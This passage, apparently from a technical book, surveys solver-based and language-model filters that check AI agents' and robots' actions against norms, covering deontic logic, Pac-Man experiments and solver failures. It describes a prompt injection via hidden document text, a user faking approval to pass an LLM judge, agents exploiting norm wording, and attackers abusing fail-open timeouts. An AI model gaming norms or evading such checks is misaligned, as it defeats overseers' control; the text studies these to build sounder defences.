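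Weights can decide even more when the rules are moral judgements. *Are You the A-hole?* (Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues, 2026) used Z3 to judge 600 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A language model identified each comment's view on four questions, such as whether the person caused harm, and scored the quality of the comment's reasoning. The researchers' own formula turned these scores into weights of up to 50 for Z3's soft rules. Z3's verdict differed from the forum's in 62% of cases. Three reviewers, who knew neither the forum's verdict nor Z3's answers to the four questions, agreed with Z3's verdict in 86% of 50 sampled cases.

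No rule in this system connects the four questions, so the solver only adds up the weights on each side of each question. The outcome is a weighted vote that depends on the formula used to set the weights. Munir and colleagues write that one expert comment of weight 50 would prevail over ten poor ones of weight 5 each, but those ten also add up to 50, so the solver could return either answer. They report no run with equal weights, which would have shown how many of the changed verdicts came from their formula and how many from counting every comment instead of only the most popular one.

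## Ethical norms as logical constraints

Suppose a cleaning robot in a care home has two rules, "do not enter a private room" and "if you enter one, announce yourself". A solver finds these rules consistent, and a filter built on them works until the robot ends up in a private room. The filter can't prevent this if, for example, a visitor pushes the robot through the door.

### When a rule is already broken

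The most direct encoding treats the first rule as a condition on where the robot is:

```
(declare-const inside Bool)        ; where the robot is now
(declare-const announce Bool)      ; the proposed action
(assert (not inside))              ; keep out
(assert (=> inside announce))      ; if inside, announce

(push)
(assert inside)                    ; the fact
(assert announce)
(check-sat)                        ; unsat, so block
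(pop)
```

The robot's position contradicts the first rule, so the formula is unsatisfiable whatever action the robot proposes. The filter blocks the announcement that the second rule requires, and it also stops the robot from leaving.

The second rule is a contrary-to-duty rule, which states what to do after another rule has been broken. Such rules are common in ethics and law, such as the rule that someone who breaks a promise should apologise, or that a driver who hits another car must stop. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) write in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* that norms differ from other constraints mainly because agents can violate them.

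One repair is to apply the ban to the act of entering instead of the robot's position:

```
(declare-const inside Bool)        ; facts
(declare-const announced Bool)
(declare-const enter Bool)         ; possible actions
(declare-const announce Bool)
(declare-const leave Bool)
(assert (not enter))
(assert (=> (and inside (not announced)) announce))
(assert (=> (and inside announced) leave))
```

Each proposal sets its own action variable to true and the others to false. A robot inside the room may now announce itself and then leave. Without the last line, it could announce itself and carry on cleaning, as if the announcement made it acceptable to stay. Hatschka and colleagues warn against confusing contrary-to-duty rules with exceptions in this way. In their example, a holiday cottage must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. Painting the fence white improves matters,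 but the cottage still shouldn't have a fence.

The repair works only for breaches the author foresaw. If the robot's loudspeaker is broken, it cannot announce itself, and the filter again blocks every action, including leaving.

### Deontic logic and Chisholm's paradox

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Its standard version adds an operator O to ordinary logic, where Op means that p is obligatory. An action is forbidden if not doing it is obligatory, and permitted if it is not forbidden. Op is true when p holds in every world where all obligations are met. "The robot is inside" and "the robot ought to be outside" can both be true, because some obligations may not be met in the actual world.

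Contrary-to-duty rules still cause trouble, as the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963. In Chisholm's example, a man ought to go and help his neighbours. With g for going and t for telling them that he is coming, the example has four statements:

| Statement | Formula |
|---|---|
| He ought to go | O(g) |
| It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them | O(g → t) |
| If he does not go, he ought not to tell them | ¬g → O(¬t) |
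| He does not go | ¬g |

In English, these statements are consistent. In standard deontic logic, the first two imply O(t), because t holds in every world where both g and g → t hold. The last two imply O(¬t). The logic has an axiom that nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden, so the four formulas contradict each other.

Writing the conditionals differently removes the contradiction but loses some of the meaning. If the second statement becomes g → O(t), it follows from the fact that he does not go, since an if-then statement with a false condition is true. If the third becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from the first. In English, none of the statements follows from the others.

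The cottage example raises a different problem. In standard deontic logic, if something is obligatory, so is everything it logically implies. A white fence is a fence, so if the fence ought to be white, there ought to be a fence, which contradicts the ban. By the same principle, an obligation to post a letter implies an obligation to post it or burn it, which the agent could apparently meet by burning it. This is known as Ross's paradox.

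Many later logics use conditional obligations, written O(p | q), meaning that p is obligatory given q. A common way to interpret them is to rank possible worlds from best to worst and require p to be true in the best worlds where q is true. For the robot, the best worlds are those where it stays out. Among the worlds where it has already entered, the best are those where it announces itself and leaves. A filter based on this ranking has to compare bad options, which a plain satisfiability check cannot do.

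### Arkin's ethical governor

One of the first filters for ethical rules was the "ethical governor", which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech designed in the late 2000s with US Army funding. It sat between an armed robot's planner and its weapons, and its rules came from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The governor permitted lethal force only if no prohibition applied and at least one obligation, such as a mission order, required it. It then estimated the damage to the surroundings and searched for an attack that kept it proportionate. In one simulated scenario, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor withheld fire because the site was protected.

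Arkin argued that such robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers, because they would not act out of fear or anger or need to shoot first to protect themselves. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey replied that robots could not reliably distinguish civilians from combatants, and that proportionality requires human judgement. Human Rights Watch made similar objections in *Losing Humanity* (2012). The philosopher Robert Sparrow asked in *Killer Robots* (2007) who could fairly be held responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime.

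Sharkey's objections concern the governor's inputs more than its logic. A rule against attacking civilians is easy to encode, but it won't protect a farmer with a shovel if the robot has classified him as a fighter with a rifle.

### The normative supervisor

Neufeld and colleagues introduced a more general filter, the normative supervisor, in 2021. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes how it works and how it can also help train an agent. At each step, the supervisor translates the situation and the norms into defeasible logic with added obligations and permissions. The theorem prover SPINdle derives which actions are forbidden, and the supervisor removes them. If no action complies, a "lesser evil" module scores each one by how much of the norm system it violates, and the supervisor offers only those that violate the least. This would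 let a robot with a broken loudspeaker leave the private room without announcing itself.

The norms can include definitions. Neufeld gives the example of a traffic rule that forbids proceeding at a red light but permits turning right if it is safe. A program needs to be told that turning right counts as proceeding, and what counts as unsafe, such as moving within a metre of another object.

The test game was *Pac-Man*, in which the player collects food pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. After eating a special pellet, Pac-Man can eat the ghosts for extra points. Neufeld gave Pac-Man a duty to be benevolent. Under the norms, eating a person is not benevolent, and eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person. Together the norms forbid eating the blue ghost, although no single norm does.

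Neufeld compared agents trained only on the game's score with agents that also received a penalty whenever the prover found their action forbidden. Each agent played 1,000 games on a small board with one ghost:

| Training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Score only | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
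| Score and penalties | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Score and penalties | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The supervisor alone prevented every violation but made the agent much worse at the game, presumably because the agent's strategy still relied on eating the ghost. Neufeld compares this to a car that reaches the boundary of a private estate before it is told it may not drive through, and has to turn back. Penalties during training taught the agent to plan around the norm, but it did not always obey. Combining the supervisor with the penalties worked best. The only violation in 1,000 games happened when Pac-Man accidentally ran into the ghost just as he ate the special pellet.

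Neufeld then added a norm explicitly permitting the agents to eat the blue ghost. After retraining without supervision, the agents ate exactly as many ghosts as the agent that had never had a duty of benevolence. Adding a permission can therefore cancel an ethical rule without changing the rule itself, so designers have to control who may add permissions as carefully as who may delete prohibitions.

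The penalties still do not handle broken duties well. Suppose an agent ought to keep a promise, and ought to apologise if it does not. It can do only one thing at a time, which is to keep the promise, apologise or do nothing. Because the agent ought to keep the promise, the logic strictly forbids the other two actions, and this overrides the weaker rule about apologising. The agent receives the same penalty for apologising as for doing nothing, so it has no reason to learn to apologise. Neufeld suggests penalties that grow with the extent of the violation, but leaves open whether an agent could learn to handle such cases from them.

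The penalties also do not depend on how a conflict came about. A parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital does not deserve punishment, but an agent that makes two incompatible promises has created its own conflict, and one might want to penalise it whichever promise it keeps. In both cases, Neufeld's method accepts any action that follows the stronger norm.

### Paying for a broken duty

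Hatschka and colleagues handle broken duties with answer set programming, in which a solver finds sets of statements that satisfy a list of rules. The rules can include weak constraints, which the solver may break but incurs a penalty for breaking, much like soft constraints in Z3.

The solver generates candidate solutions that specify, for each action, whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent takes it. It rejects any solution in which the agent omits an obligatory action or takes a forbidden one. Each norm is a weak constraint that adds a penalty if the solution lacks the corresponding duty. Suppose one norm bans fences at a cottage that already has one. No solution can contain the ban, so the solver leaves it out and adds the penalty. Another weak constraint then makes it obligatory for the fence to be white. Breaking the ban adds a penalty instead of causing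 a contradiction, so the other norms still apply.

The researchers also tested an exception that permits fences at cottages by the sea. As intended, the solver did not require a seaside fence to be white, because a fence there breaks no rule.

Hatschka and colleagues then replaced the logic in the normative supervisor with their own encoding and ran 1,000 games of *Pac-Man* on a larger board with two ghosts. When Pac-Man had to spare both ghosts, he ate 0.031 per game, compared with 0.043 in the published results for the original supervisor, and won about as often. When he had to spare only the blue ghost, he ate 0.001 blue ghosts per game instead of 0.01, but won 90.6% of games instead of 94.0%. They think the new version probably lets Pac-Man lose a game rather than eat a forbidden ghost. The new encoding also took about a third less time.

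A person still had to work out how Pac-Man might break the rule. The encoding lists positions from which a move could lead to eating a ghost, and forbids those moves. Listing these positions is feasible in a maze, but Hatschka and colleagues give "See to it that the child stays dry" as an example where it would be much harder. Besides not splashing the child, the agent might have to keep the child indoors if rain is coming, so it has to predict the weather as well as the effects of its own actions.

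### Duties that cover a whole policy

Some duties concern an agent's behaviour over time, so the designer may prefer to build them into its policy, the plan that assigns an action to each situation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital and ought to avoid a children's playground. In their simulation, the drone moves in the intended direction only 70% of the time and otherwise slips in another. It might be impossible to guarantee that the drone never flies over the playground, so they use duties such as avoiding it with a probability of at least 75%. One algorithm checks whether a policy meets such a duty, and another adjusts the policy until it does.

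*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, June 2025) extends this approach with an algorithm that improves the agent's reward step by step while considering only policies that satisfy the duty. Makarova and Abbas prove that the algorithm reaches a local optimum, but a very different permitted policy might still earn more reward.

Makarova and Abbas motivate their approach with a home-care robot that must remind someone to take their medication, help them shower and make breakfast. The fastest order may not be the right one. On most days, breakfast should follow the shower, medication should follow breakfast except on fasting days, and the robot should let the person linger over coffee. A reward that balances all this is hard to design, so they keep these norms separate from the reward for finishing quickly.

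*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, March 2026), a doctoral thesis, deals with norms on which the people affected disagree. It presents a system called π-NoCCHIO, in which advisers judge the learning agent's actions. The advisers represent parties such as the user, the manufacturer and the police, and argue for and against applying a norm in a given situation. For example, a passenger's medical emergency might defeat a ban on speeding, and the arrival of an ambulance might defeat that argument and restore the ban. Writing these arguments by hand would take a lot of work, so Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts them from data.

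The thesis also examines "norm avoidance", in which an agent obeys a norm's wording but defeats its purpose. For example, a taxi that may speed in an emergency could learn to pick up sick passengers so that it can speed. The airline agent that upgraded a ticket to make it cancellable did something similar. Alcaraz proposes ways to discourage such behaviour, and tests them both when the agent disables the norm and when an outside event does. The distinction matters because a taxi that happens to have a sick passenger should still be allowed to speed.

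### Words without fixed boundaries

All of these systems need someone to define terms such as "harm", "reasonable" and "consent". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule banning vehicles from a park, which clearly covers cars but less clearly covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called this feature of language "open texture" and argued that no drafting could remove it, because lawmakers cannot foresee every case. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied that even apparently clear cases depend on the rule's purpose. A military truck is a vehicle, but the rule may not be meant to stop veterans from mounting one as a war memorial.

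A solver needs `vehicle` to be true or false. A designer can replace the word with a measurable proxy, such as "has a motor and weighs over 50 kilograms". The proxy gives the same answer every time, and anyone who disagrees can point to the number they would change. But this proxy bans a heavy electric wheelchair and admits a light electric scooter that can reach 40 km/h. Neufeld's one-metre definition of "unsafe" has the same weakness. It counts parking slowly beside a wall as unsafe, but not passing a pedestrian at high speed with 1.1 metres to spare.

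A proxy can also leave out what matters about a concept. If a filter defines "consent" as a ticked box, it will accept a tick from a person who was misled about what they were agreeing to. An agent that needs ticks to complete its task may learn which misleading descriptions get people to tick the box.

### Asking a language model to judge

A language model can apply a vague term without a definition. Google offers this approach in its semantic governance policies, which were available in preview as of November 2026, according to *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026). Administrators write rules in plain English, and a language model compares each proposed tool call with them. According to Google Cloud's *Overview*, the service does not translate the rules into a policy language. The model receives the conversation, the available tools,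 the rules and the proposed call, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A separate check, on by default, tests whether the call matches what the user asked for.

Pogorelec describes Google's example of a finance team's assistant with one rule, which is to keep unreleased quarterly results within the company. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. In another case, the assistant reads a document with hidden text telling it to delete draft forecasts. No rule mentions deletion, but the judge blocks it because the user never asked for it. Such a check would be hard to write as a formula, since it depends on what a request means.

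But the judge works best with precise rules. Google Cloud advises administrators to use specific numbers, because language models handle them better than words like "reasonable" or "expensive". It gives a ban on creating servers that are "too expensive" as an example of a poor rule. A better rule limits servers to 72 hours and excludes certain types. A solver could enforce the better rule without a language model, so the judge is least reliable on vague rules, where it is needed most.

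The judge also depends on the facts in the conversation. In another of Google's examples, an agent may not start a marketing campaign without a manager's approval. The user writes that a named vice-president has approved the 50,000-dollar budget, and the judge allows the call, although nobody has asked the vice-president. Like the booking time, the approval should come from a record that the user cannot edit.

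A Google engineer quoted by Pogorelec warns that verdicts "may vary" because they come from a language model. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* describes a dry-run mode that records verdicts and reasons without blocking anything, so customers can measure this variation before relying on the service.

A designer can also restrict the judge to the vague word and leave the rest to the solver. Suppose an assistant may share medical files only with the patient's consent. The judge reads the patient's message and answers "yes", "no" or "unclear", and the filter applies this rule:

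```
(assert (= allowed (or (not medical) consent)))
(assert medical)                   ; from the file's label
                                   ; unclear: consent left open
```

If the answer is "unclear", the compliance and proof questions together give an undetermined result, and the filter can pass the case to a person. The judge's "yes" can still be wrong, but the judge cannot by itself exempt a medical file from the consent requirement.

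### Passing the case to a person

A person can ask the patient what they meant, consider circumstances that nobody encoded and take responsibility for the decision. But human review takes time. If an agent makes 10,000 calls a day and 2% are unclear, someone has to review 200 cases, which takes ten hours at three minutes each. Review is also too slow when a car has to swerve. Reviewers who approve nearly everything may stop reading carefully.

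People also disagree about borderline cases, as the comparisons of driving manoeuvres showed. A company can reduce these disagreements by recording each decision with its reasons and turning frequent cases into new rules, much as courts do with precedents. There should then be fewer unclear cases, although new situations will keep producing them.

For the care-home robot, a designer might use all three methods: a map to define which rooms are private, a language model to classify whether "come in, dear" was an invitation to the robot, and staff to decide what to do about a confused resident who says yes to everything.

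### Absolute bans and small risks

Even a perfectly clear ban needs a risk threshold, as shields do in random environments. A ban on every action with any chance of causing a death would keep a delivery van in its depot, and a ban only on actions that are certain to kill would let it drive through a crowd at night with its lights off. Suppose the designer sets the limit at 5%, so that the filter blocks any action with a higher chance of causing a death. (A real limit would be far lower, but the arithmetic works in the same way.)

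Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that such limits lead to contradictory verdicts. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop it is to shoot the skier. On the theory they examine, shooting is permissible if the skier means to kill and absolutely wrong if the skier is innocent. Nobody knows which is true, so the theory needs a limit on how likely the skier can be to be innocent if shooting is to be permissible. They then add a second skier who threatens another group. Each shooting can fall within the limit even though the chance that the two shootings together kill at least one innocent person exceeds it.

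With a limit of 5% and two independent actions that each carry a 4% chance of a violation, the combined chance is

1 − 0.96² = 0.0784

or 7.84%. Each action passes alone, but a plan containing both does not. The verdict therefore depends on how the agent divides its work, just as two refunds of 100 euros passed a cap that blocked one of 200.

Jackson and Smith take this as evidence against absolute bans. Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch (2008) reply in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* that such bans protect individuals. On this view, two actions that endanger different people are both permissible, because neither person faces more than a 4% risk, even though the combined risk is higher. A filter could apply this idea by tracking the risk to each person and blocking the second action if both endangered the same person. But it would also let an agent expose a million people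 to a 4% risk each, which would be expected to kill 40,000.

Another possible reply is that the limit applies to everything the agent does, so that it may do either action but not both. In the same way, a guest may be free to take either of the last two slices of cake but not both. The filter would keep a running total of risk. However, an agent that ran long enough would eventually use up its allowance and have to stop. A company could also avoid the limit by running two copies of the agent, each with its own total.

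The three ways of applying the limit give different results:

| The 5% limit applies to | Actions proposed separately | Actions proposed as one plan |
|---|---|---|
| Each proposal | both pass | blocked |
| The risk to each person, if the actions endanger different people | both pass | passes |
| The risk to each person, if they endanger the same person | second blocked | blocked |
| The agent's total risk | second blocked | blocked |

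Sergio Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, rejects the assumption that a rule about killing can be turned into a rule about risk by multiplying by a probability. Knowingly killing someone and risking someone's death are different actions, and different principles can govern them. A filter could follow this by absolutely forbidding attacks on anyone it has identified as a civilian and applying a separate duty of care in uncertain cases. The designer would still have to decide how much care is enough, but that limit would no longer have to serve as an absolute ban.

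The drone's duty has the same ambiguity. If each flight must avoid the playground with a probability of at least 75%, a route with a 20% chance of crossing it is acceptable. Over two flights, the chance of at least one crossing is 36%, which is too high if the 75% applies to both flights together. The designer has to decide whether the duty applies to a flight, a day or the drone's whole working life, and the logic can express any of these choices.

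### Whether ethics consists of rules

If the care-home robot hears someone fall behind a private door and nobody answers when it calls out, the rule against entering seems to give the wrong result. Philosophers disagree about what such cases show, and therefore about what an ethical filter should be.

Moral particularists think that ethics does not consist of rules. Jonathan Dancy, who defends this view in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), argues that the same fact can count for an action in one situation and not in another. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if the friend stole it from a library. A rule could include an exception for stolen books, but Dancy would expect further exceptions without end. On this view, privacy might be no reason at all to stay out of the room of someone who has fallen.

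Critics such as Brad Hooker reply that people need to know what to expect from one another, and that they can't easily rely on someone who gives no promise or rule a fixed importance. This objection seems even stronger for an AI system used by thousands of strangers. A particularist could still accept a filter for company policies and traffic laws, which people created as rules. For ethical questions, they would probably prefer a judge that considers the whole situation and uses rules only as reminders of what often matters.

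Defenders of absolute constraints believe that some actions, such as deliberately killing an innocent person, are wrong whatever the benefit, so a hard rule suits their view. The filter also checks only its own agent's actions, which matches Robert Nozick's idea of a "side constraint" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Someone who accepts a side constraint against killing may not kill one person even to stop others from killing five. An absolutist would want only a few such rules, probably not including privacy, so the robot could enter the room.

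An absolutist would object to a "lesser evil" module that selects the least serious forbidden killing. Many absolutists think such a module should never be necessary, because an agent can obey any number of prohibitions by doing nothing. That works for an agent that sends emails, but a car travelling at 100 km/h cannot do nothing. Makarova and Abbas use a logic in which duties follow from maximising some measure of value. An absolutist might also reject this logic, because an absolute constraint is supposed to hold even when breaking it would produce more value.

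Consequentialists judge actions by their results, so they treat rules only as means. J. J. C. Smart criticised following a rule even when breaking it would clearly do more good as "rule worship". But a consequentialist can support a hard filter. R. M. Hare argued in *Moral Thinking* (1981) that people should usually follow simple rules because they lack time and information and tend to make exceptions in their own favour. Similar reasoning supports a filter for an AI system that misjudges consequences or that users can talk into exceptions.

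The consequentialist would compare the harm a filter prevents with the harm it causes. Suppose that in a year a filter on entering private rooms prevents 500 intrusions, each counted as 1 unit of harm, and delays help in two emergencies, each delay counted as 100 units. The filter's net benefit is 300. An exception for the sound of a fall might prevent both delays while allowing only 20 extra intrusions, which would raise the net benefit to 480. The consequentialist would add the exception and keep counting intrusions and delays, in case residents learn to bring the robot in by dropping a heavy book.

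## Timeouts, dead ends and solver errors

A filter with the right rules and correct facts can still fail to get a usable answer. The solver may time out, return "unknown", crash or, occasionally, return a wrong verdict. The designer has to decide in advance what the agent does in each case.

### Rules that a solver can always decide

A type of formula is decidable if some method gives the right answer for every formula of that type, given enough time. Formulas are decidable if every variable is true-or-false or has a limited set of options, such as three cabin classes, because a solver could try every combination. Linear arithmetic is also decidable. It allows addition, comparison and multiplication by a fixed number, which is enough for refund caps, 24-hour limits and running totals.

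A rule that multiplies two unknown whole numbers falls outside this group, and no method can decide every formula of that kind. Even a short equation can be very hard to solve. Finding three whole numbers whose cubes add up to 42 took mathematicians until 2019 and more than a million hours of computing time. Statements about "all" objects cause similar trouble when they involve functions, such as "the tool that ran at step t". Kamath and colleagues' rule language for Agent-C allows both multiplication and statements about every step, so someone could write a rule in it that Z3 cannot decide.

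Authors can often avoid the problem by rewriting the rule. Suppose an agent may book a trip only if the total fare is at most 2,000 euros:

```
(declare-const passengers Int)
(declare-const fare Int)               ; per person
(assert (<= (* passengers fare) 2000))
```

If the filter knows either number, the rule is linear. If it knows neither, the rule multiplies two unknowns. But if a booking can have only one to three passengers, the author can list the cases:

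```
(assert (or (and (= passengers 1) (<= fare 2000))
            (and (= passengers 2) (<= (* 2 fare) 2000))
            (and (= passengers 3) (<= (* 3 fare) 2000))))
```

Every multiplication now involves a fixed number, so the solver can always decide the rule. Listing cases also removes many uses of "for all". For example, a trace has a finite number of past steps, so a rule about all of them becomes one check per step.

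Decidable formulas can still be slow to solve. *LLM2SMT* (Janota and Olšák, 2026) describes a chain in which each value equals the next by one of two routes. The first and last values must therefore be equal, so a formula that denies this is unsatisfiable. But a standard solver tries both routes for every link, which gives more than a billion combinations for 30 links. A preprocessing step solves the problem at once by detecting that both routes make each value equal the next.

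Slow checks can be hard to predict. *More Powerful Constant Value Checking with SMT Solving* (2026) describes a tool that uses Z3 to check values in Java programs. In one set of tests, the checks that finished took less than two seconds, but it was not obvious from the code which checks would time out.

### How long checks take

Most published times for solver-based filters cover a whole task or a turn of conversation. The closest figures for single checks come from related uses of solvers. *ORSMT* (2026), which checks optimisation models written by language models, gave each problem 10 seconds. It decided 2,860 of 3,034 problems, and some of the others had no usable model to check.

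| Source | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Tiffany and colleagues | one policy check in ordinary code | under 1 ms |
| *ORSMT* | solver checks for one problem | median 0.4 s |
| *Soteria* | planning for one turn of conversation | median 0.4 to 2.7 s, depending on the model |
| *PolicyGuard* | delay per task from a language model as checker | 13 to 45 s |
| Kamath and colleagues | whole task with a Z3 filter | 480 s, compared with 333 s unfiltered |

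The extra 147 seconds in the last row include the time the model takes to write new calls after a refusal, so they are a poor measure of Z3's speed.

A half-second check is usually fast enough for a tool-calling agent. In the *Soteria* tests, the agent took a median of 0.6 to 1.6 seconds per turn, not counting planning. The worst case is more of a concern. Kamath and colleagues gave Z3 up to two minutes per check, which is acceptable for an overnight job but not for a customer waiting in a chat.

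A vehicle has much less time. The car in the earlier braking example had 5 metres to spare, which it covers in a quarter of a second at 20 m/s. A 0.4-second check would finish too late, and the car would travel 200 metres during a 10-second timeout. Vehicle designers should therefore do the solving at the design stage, as with many shields, or use a rule such as d ≥ v²/2a that ordinary code can evaluate almost instantly.

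### Failing open and failing closed

A filter fails open if it permits the action when no answer arrives, and fails closed if it blocks it. In Python, the difference can be a single line:

```
if solver.check() == unsat: block()   # "unknown" passes
if solver.check() != sat:   block()   # "unknown" is blocked
```

Both lines use the compliance question and differ only when the solver returns neither "satisfiable" nor "unsatisfiable", so a programmer may not notice the difference until a check times out. Agent-C fails closed, because it discards a call unless Z3 returns "satisfiable". A filter that uses the proof question fails closed if it permits a call only when the solver returns "unsatisfiable".

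Suppose a filter checks 10,000 calls a day and gets no answer for 50 of them. If 2% of those 50 break the rules, failing open (allowing them all) lets through about one forbidden call a day, and failing closed (blocking them all) stops about 49 legitimate ones. If a forbidden refund costs 200 euros and each legitimate call blocked costs 3 euros in staff time, failing open costs about 200 euros a day and failing closed about 147.

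A customer who discovers that a certain request makes the solver time out can repeat it deliberately, and a filter that fails open will approve it every time. If the filter fails closed, an attacker can only cause delays, such as by sending slow requests that hold up other customers. Filters should therefore fail closed for payments and deletions, though failing open may be reasonable for a flight lookup.

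Z3 accepts a time limit in milliseconds, but a call that usually finishes within the limit may time out when the server is busy. Z3 can also limit the amount of work it does, which makes results easier to reproduce. Neither limit is certain to stop a solver that is stuck because of a bug. *ELFuzz* (2025) found two bugs that send cvc5 into an infinite loop, one of them while it is still reading its input. The filter should therefore run the solver as a separate process that another program can stop.

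### Fallback actions

A car needs a fallback action that the filter has already proved to be permitted. Without one, if the filter fails closed and refuses every proposal, a car moving at 20 m/s keeps going with no approved way to steer or brake.

The earlier braking rule provides one, because it approves an action only if full braking afterwards will still stop the car in time. Suppose the car is 100 metres from a fixed obstacle, and the filter approves one more second at 20 m/s. If the next check times out, the car is 80 metres from the obstacle and needs 40 metres to stop. It can hold its speed for two more seconds while the filter reruns the check, but then it has to brake.

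Braking at every timeout would create a new danger. If the car makes ten checks a second and one in 1,000 times out, it would brake hard about every 100 seconds and surprise the driver behind. Stopping can also be the wrong fallback, for instance on a railway crossing, where the car should first drive clear.

For a tool-calling agent, doing nothing is often safe, unless it still owes a customer a refund. A transfer to a member of staff is usually better, provided that the rules permit it. The designer can test this before deployment by adding one line to a consistent set of rules:

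```
(assert (not transfer_allowed))
(check-sat)          ; unsat: the rules never forbid a transfer
```

At run time, the agent should be able to make the fallback transfer without consulting the solver again. Otherwise a timeout or a contradiction in the facts would block the transfer along with every other action.

### Retries and handover

A blocked agent may keep retrying for a long time. Tiffany and colleagues compared their filter with a simpler one that only lists the permitted tools. With the simpler filter, an agent that thought it needed an unlisted tool retried until it reached the limit of 200 attempts. Agent-C stops after a set number of attempts and adds an error message to the conversation with possible reasons.

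More retries help with only some failures. *Soteria* gives its planner eight retries to produce a plan that passes verification. When the planner could use ready-made plans for standard procedures, 65 of 68 plans passed, almost half on the first attempt. When it had to write everything itself, only 38 of 60 passed. The plans it wrote itself tended to break policy rules, and the planner could fix this only by redesigning the plan. With ready-made plans, the failures that remained were mostly syntax errors, which the planner could correct from the error message.

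The agent can safely repeat a solver check because no action has run yet. But if a payment times out, the bank may already have sent the money, and retrying could pay twice. *Soteria* reports such a failure to the agent, which can try again, so a careful design would have the agent look up the payment before retrying.

When the retries run out, the case can go to a person, who needs to know whether the solver found the call forbidden or gave no answer. The handover also needs a time limit and a default action, such as cancelling the request after a day and telling the customer. If a driver takes eight seconds to look up and take the wheel, the car may travel 160 metres in that time, so it must still be able to stop by itself.

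### Wrong answers

Solvers are large programs, and they contain bugs. According to *Solidifying Modern SMT Solvers* (Winterer, 2024), there was little reason in early 2019 to doubt Z3 or CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5. That changed when Winterer, Zhang and Su tested both solvers with formulas whose answers were known in advance (*Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, 2020).

Their method combines two formulas that have the same answer. Take two satisfiable ones, x > 0 ∧ x > 1 and y < 0 ∧ y < 1. The method introduces a new variable z = x + y, which means that x = z − y and y = z − x, and uses this to replace some occurrences of x and y:

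(x > 0 ∧ z − y > 1) ∧ (z − x < 0 ∧ y < 1)

Any x and y that satisfied the original formulas still work here if z is their sum, so a solver that returns "unsatisfiable" is wrong. In four months, the researchers found 45 confirmed bugs. Of these, 29 could produce a wrong verdict, and 24 of those were in Z3.

Simpler methods found more bugs. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) describes a tool of little more than 200 lines of code that found 819 confirmed bugs by swapping operators in existing formulas, for example < for ≤. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Fuzzing SMT Solvers via Two-Dimensional Input*, varied the solvers' settings as well as the formulas and found 518 bugs in six months. Winterer and Su (2024), in *Validating SMT Solvers for Correctness and Performance via Grammar-Based Enumeration*, systematically tested formulas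 generated from a grammar and found 102 bugs, 84 of them confirmed.

Winterer and collaborators reported 1,825 solver bugs between July 2019 and July 2024. Of these, 483 produced wrong verdicts. Among those 483, 395 were in Z3, and 286 appeared in the solvers' default modes. Winterer's later tests suggest that recent versions are more often correct, but that newer releases of Z3 are slower. An upgrade could therefore push a check past its time limit.

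Researchers have continued to find bugs since 2025, though wrong verdicts were a small share in the one campaign that counted them separately. Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025), in *Once4All*, reported 45 bugs in Z3 and cvc5. Of these, 35 were crashes, 6 produced example values that did not satisfy the formula, and 4 gave a wrong verdict. Three of the Z3 bugs had gone unnoticed for more than six years, but most of the bugs affected only development versions, so a filter should use a released version. In a six-month campaign, Maltsis and Winterer (2026), in *Typed Template Fuzzing*, found 19 new bugs in Z3 and 20 in cvc5. In one case, Z3 claimed that whole numbers a and b exist such that

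12 = b × (a / 0.57936)

This would require a × b to equal 6.95232, which is impossible for whole numbers. Z3's developers quickly fixed the bug. The formula multiplies two unknown whole numbers, so avoiding rules that do this may also reduce exposure to bugs.

### Checking the solver's answer

Under the compliance question, a wrong "satisfiable" is the dangerous mistake because it lets a forbidden action through. It is easier to catch than a wrong "unsatisfiable" because the solver can return example values with it. For rules without "for all", a short program can insert those values into the formula and check whether every condition holds. In the example above, any values that Z3 returned would fail this check. Under the proof question, the dangerous mistake is a wrong "unsatisfiable", which comes with no values to check.

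A second solver can help with both timeouts and solver errors, depending on how the filter uses it. Sun and colleagues found wrong verdicts by giving the same formula to Z3 and cvc5 and looking for disagreements. A filter can do the same and block the action if the solvers disagree, but it will time out more often if it needs both answers, and it will miss any mistake the solvers share. A filter that accepts whichever answer arrives first times out less often but loses the protection against errors.

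The other remedy is to have the solver produce a proof that a small separate program can check. In the earlier voucher example, the solver only has to report that the limits of 100 and 10 euros add up to less than the 120 owed. The checker repeats the addition, so its result doesn't depend on the search that found the contradiction. The checker can also be short enough for a person to review.

Proofs are harder to obtain for larger problems. Janota and Olšák had a language model write an entire SMT solver for formulas about equality, including code that turns "unsatisfiable" results into proofs for Lean. The solver handled 7,468 benchmark problems, compared with 7,500 for Z3, but Lean confirmed only 285 of 4,169 proofs, about 7%. Most of the others failed because an automatic proof step did not succeed or Lean ran out of time. The researchers found no erroneous proofs, and they note that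 more suitable methods of producing proofs exist. A filter that accepted only confirmed proofs from this solver would have to treat the other 93% of these results as missing answers.
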